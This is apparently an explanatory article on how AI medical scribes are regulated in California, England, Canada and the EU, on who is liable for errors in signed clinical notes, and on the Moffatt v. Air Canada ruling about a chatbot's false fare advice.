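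PYMNTS reports that California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages that no clinician has read. A message that a clinician has read needs no disclaimer, even if the clinician missed a mistake in it. PYMNTS also reports that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has no specific rule about telling patients that an AI scribe is in use. Telling patients lets them object to a recording and may prompt them to check their notes, but it does not make the notes more accurate.

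According to the Auditor General of Ontario, England's National Health Service directed hospitals and health professionals in April 2025 to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices, and it requires vendors to meet clinical standards for accuracy. Class I is the lowest-risk category, in which manufacturers generally certify their own products, so registration doesn't mean an independent laboratory has tested the notes.

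A participant told the C.D. Howe meeting that AI scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices. Canada therefore relies heavily on purchasing to control them, but Ontario's clinicians can still buy scribes that the province hasn't approved. Infoway's national programme drew on Ontario's early work but added live demonstrations, which the Auditor General had found missing in Ontario.

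The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, but not the use of AI for ordinary clinical notes. It lists emergency triage systems as high-risk, so they will have to meet requirements for risk management and human oversight once those provisions apply. An AI scribe that only drafts notes for a doctor isn't on that list, although one that also suggests diagnoses could count as a medical device and face stricter rules. This follows the same reasoning as the test above, since a triage error is more dangerous and harder to catch than an error in a draft note.

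### Who answers for a signed note

The clinician who signs a note is responsible for its contents, whether she typed it or a scribe drafted it. Rhode Island's duty to review makes this explicit. LAMMICO, a medical liability insurer in Louisiana, advises clinicians to review every note before signing because scribes can omit context or attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Louisiana's new law protects professionals from civil liability for failing to disclose the recording, unless they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully. It doesn't excuse a false entry that harms a patient.

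Even when a doctor has signed a note, a clinic that gave its doctors no time to check, or a vendor that concealed a known fault, might share the blame for an error under ordinary negligence or contract law. The National Law Review article advises developers of predictive tools that they may still have obligations under customer contracts and other laws after HTI-5. How courts would divide responsibility for an invented entry is unsettled. A fair division would take account of who could have prevented the error. A purchasing agency, for example, can test 20 AI scribes before choosing one, which an individual doctor can't do.

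The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A customer whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

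Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

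The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. It concerns a company's own chatbot, a customer who reasonably relied on it, and a small financial loss. The closest medical parallel is a hospital whose website chatbot tells a patient that she can eat before an operation when she should fast. If she got the same advice from a general chatbot unconnected to the hospital, the ruling would give her little help against the hospital. It also doesn't address what happens when a professional checks an AI's statement and adopts it as her own, as a doctor does when she signs an AI scribe's note.
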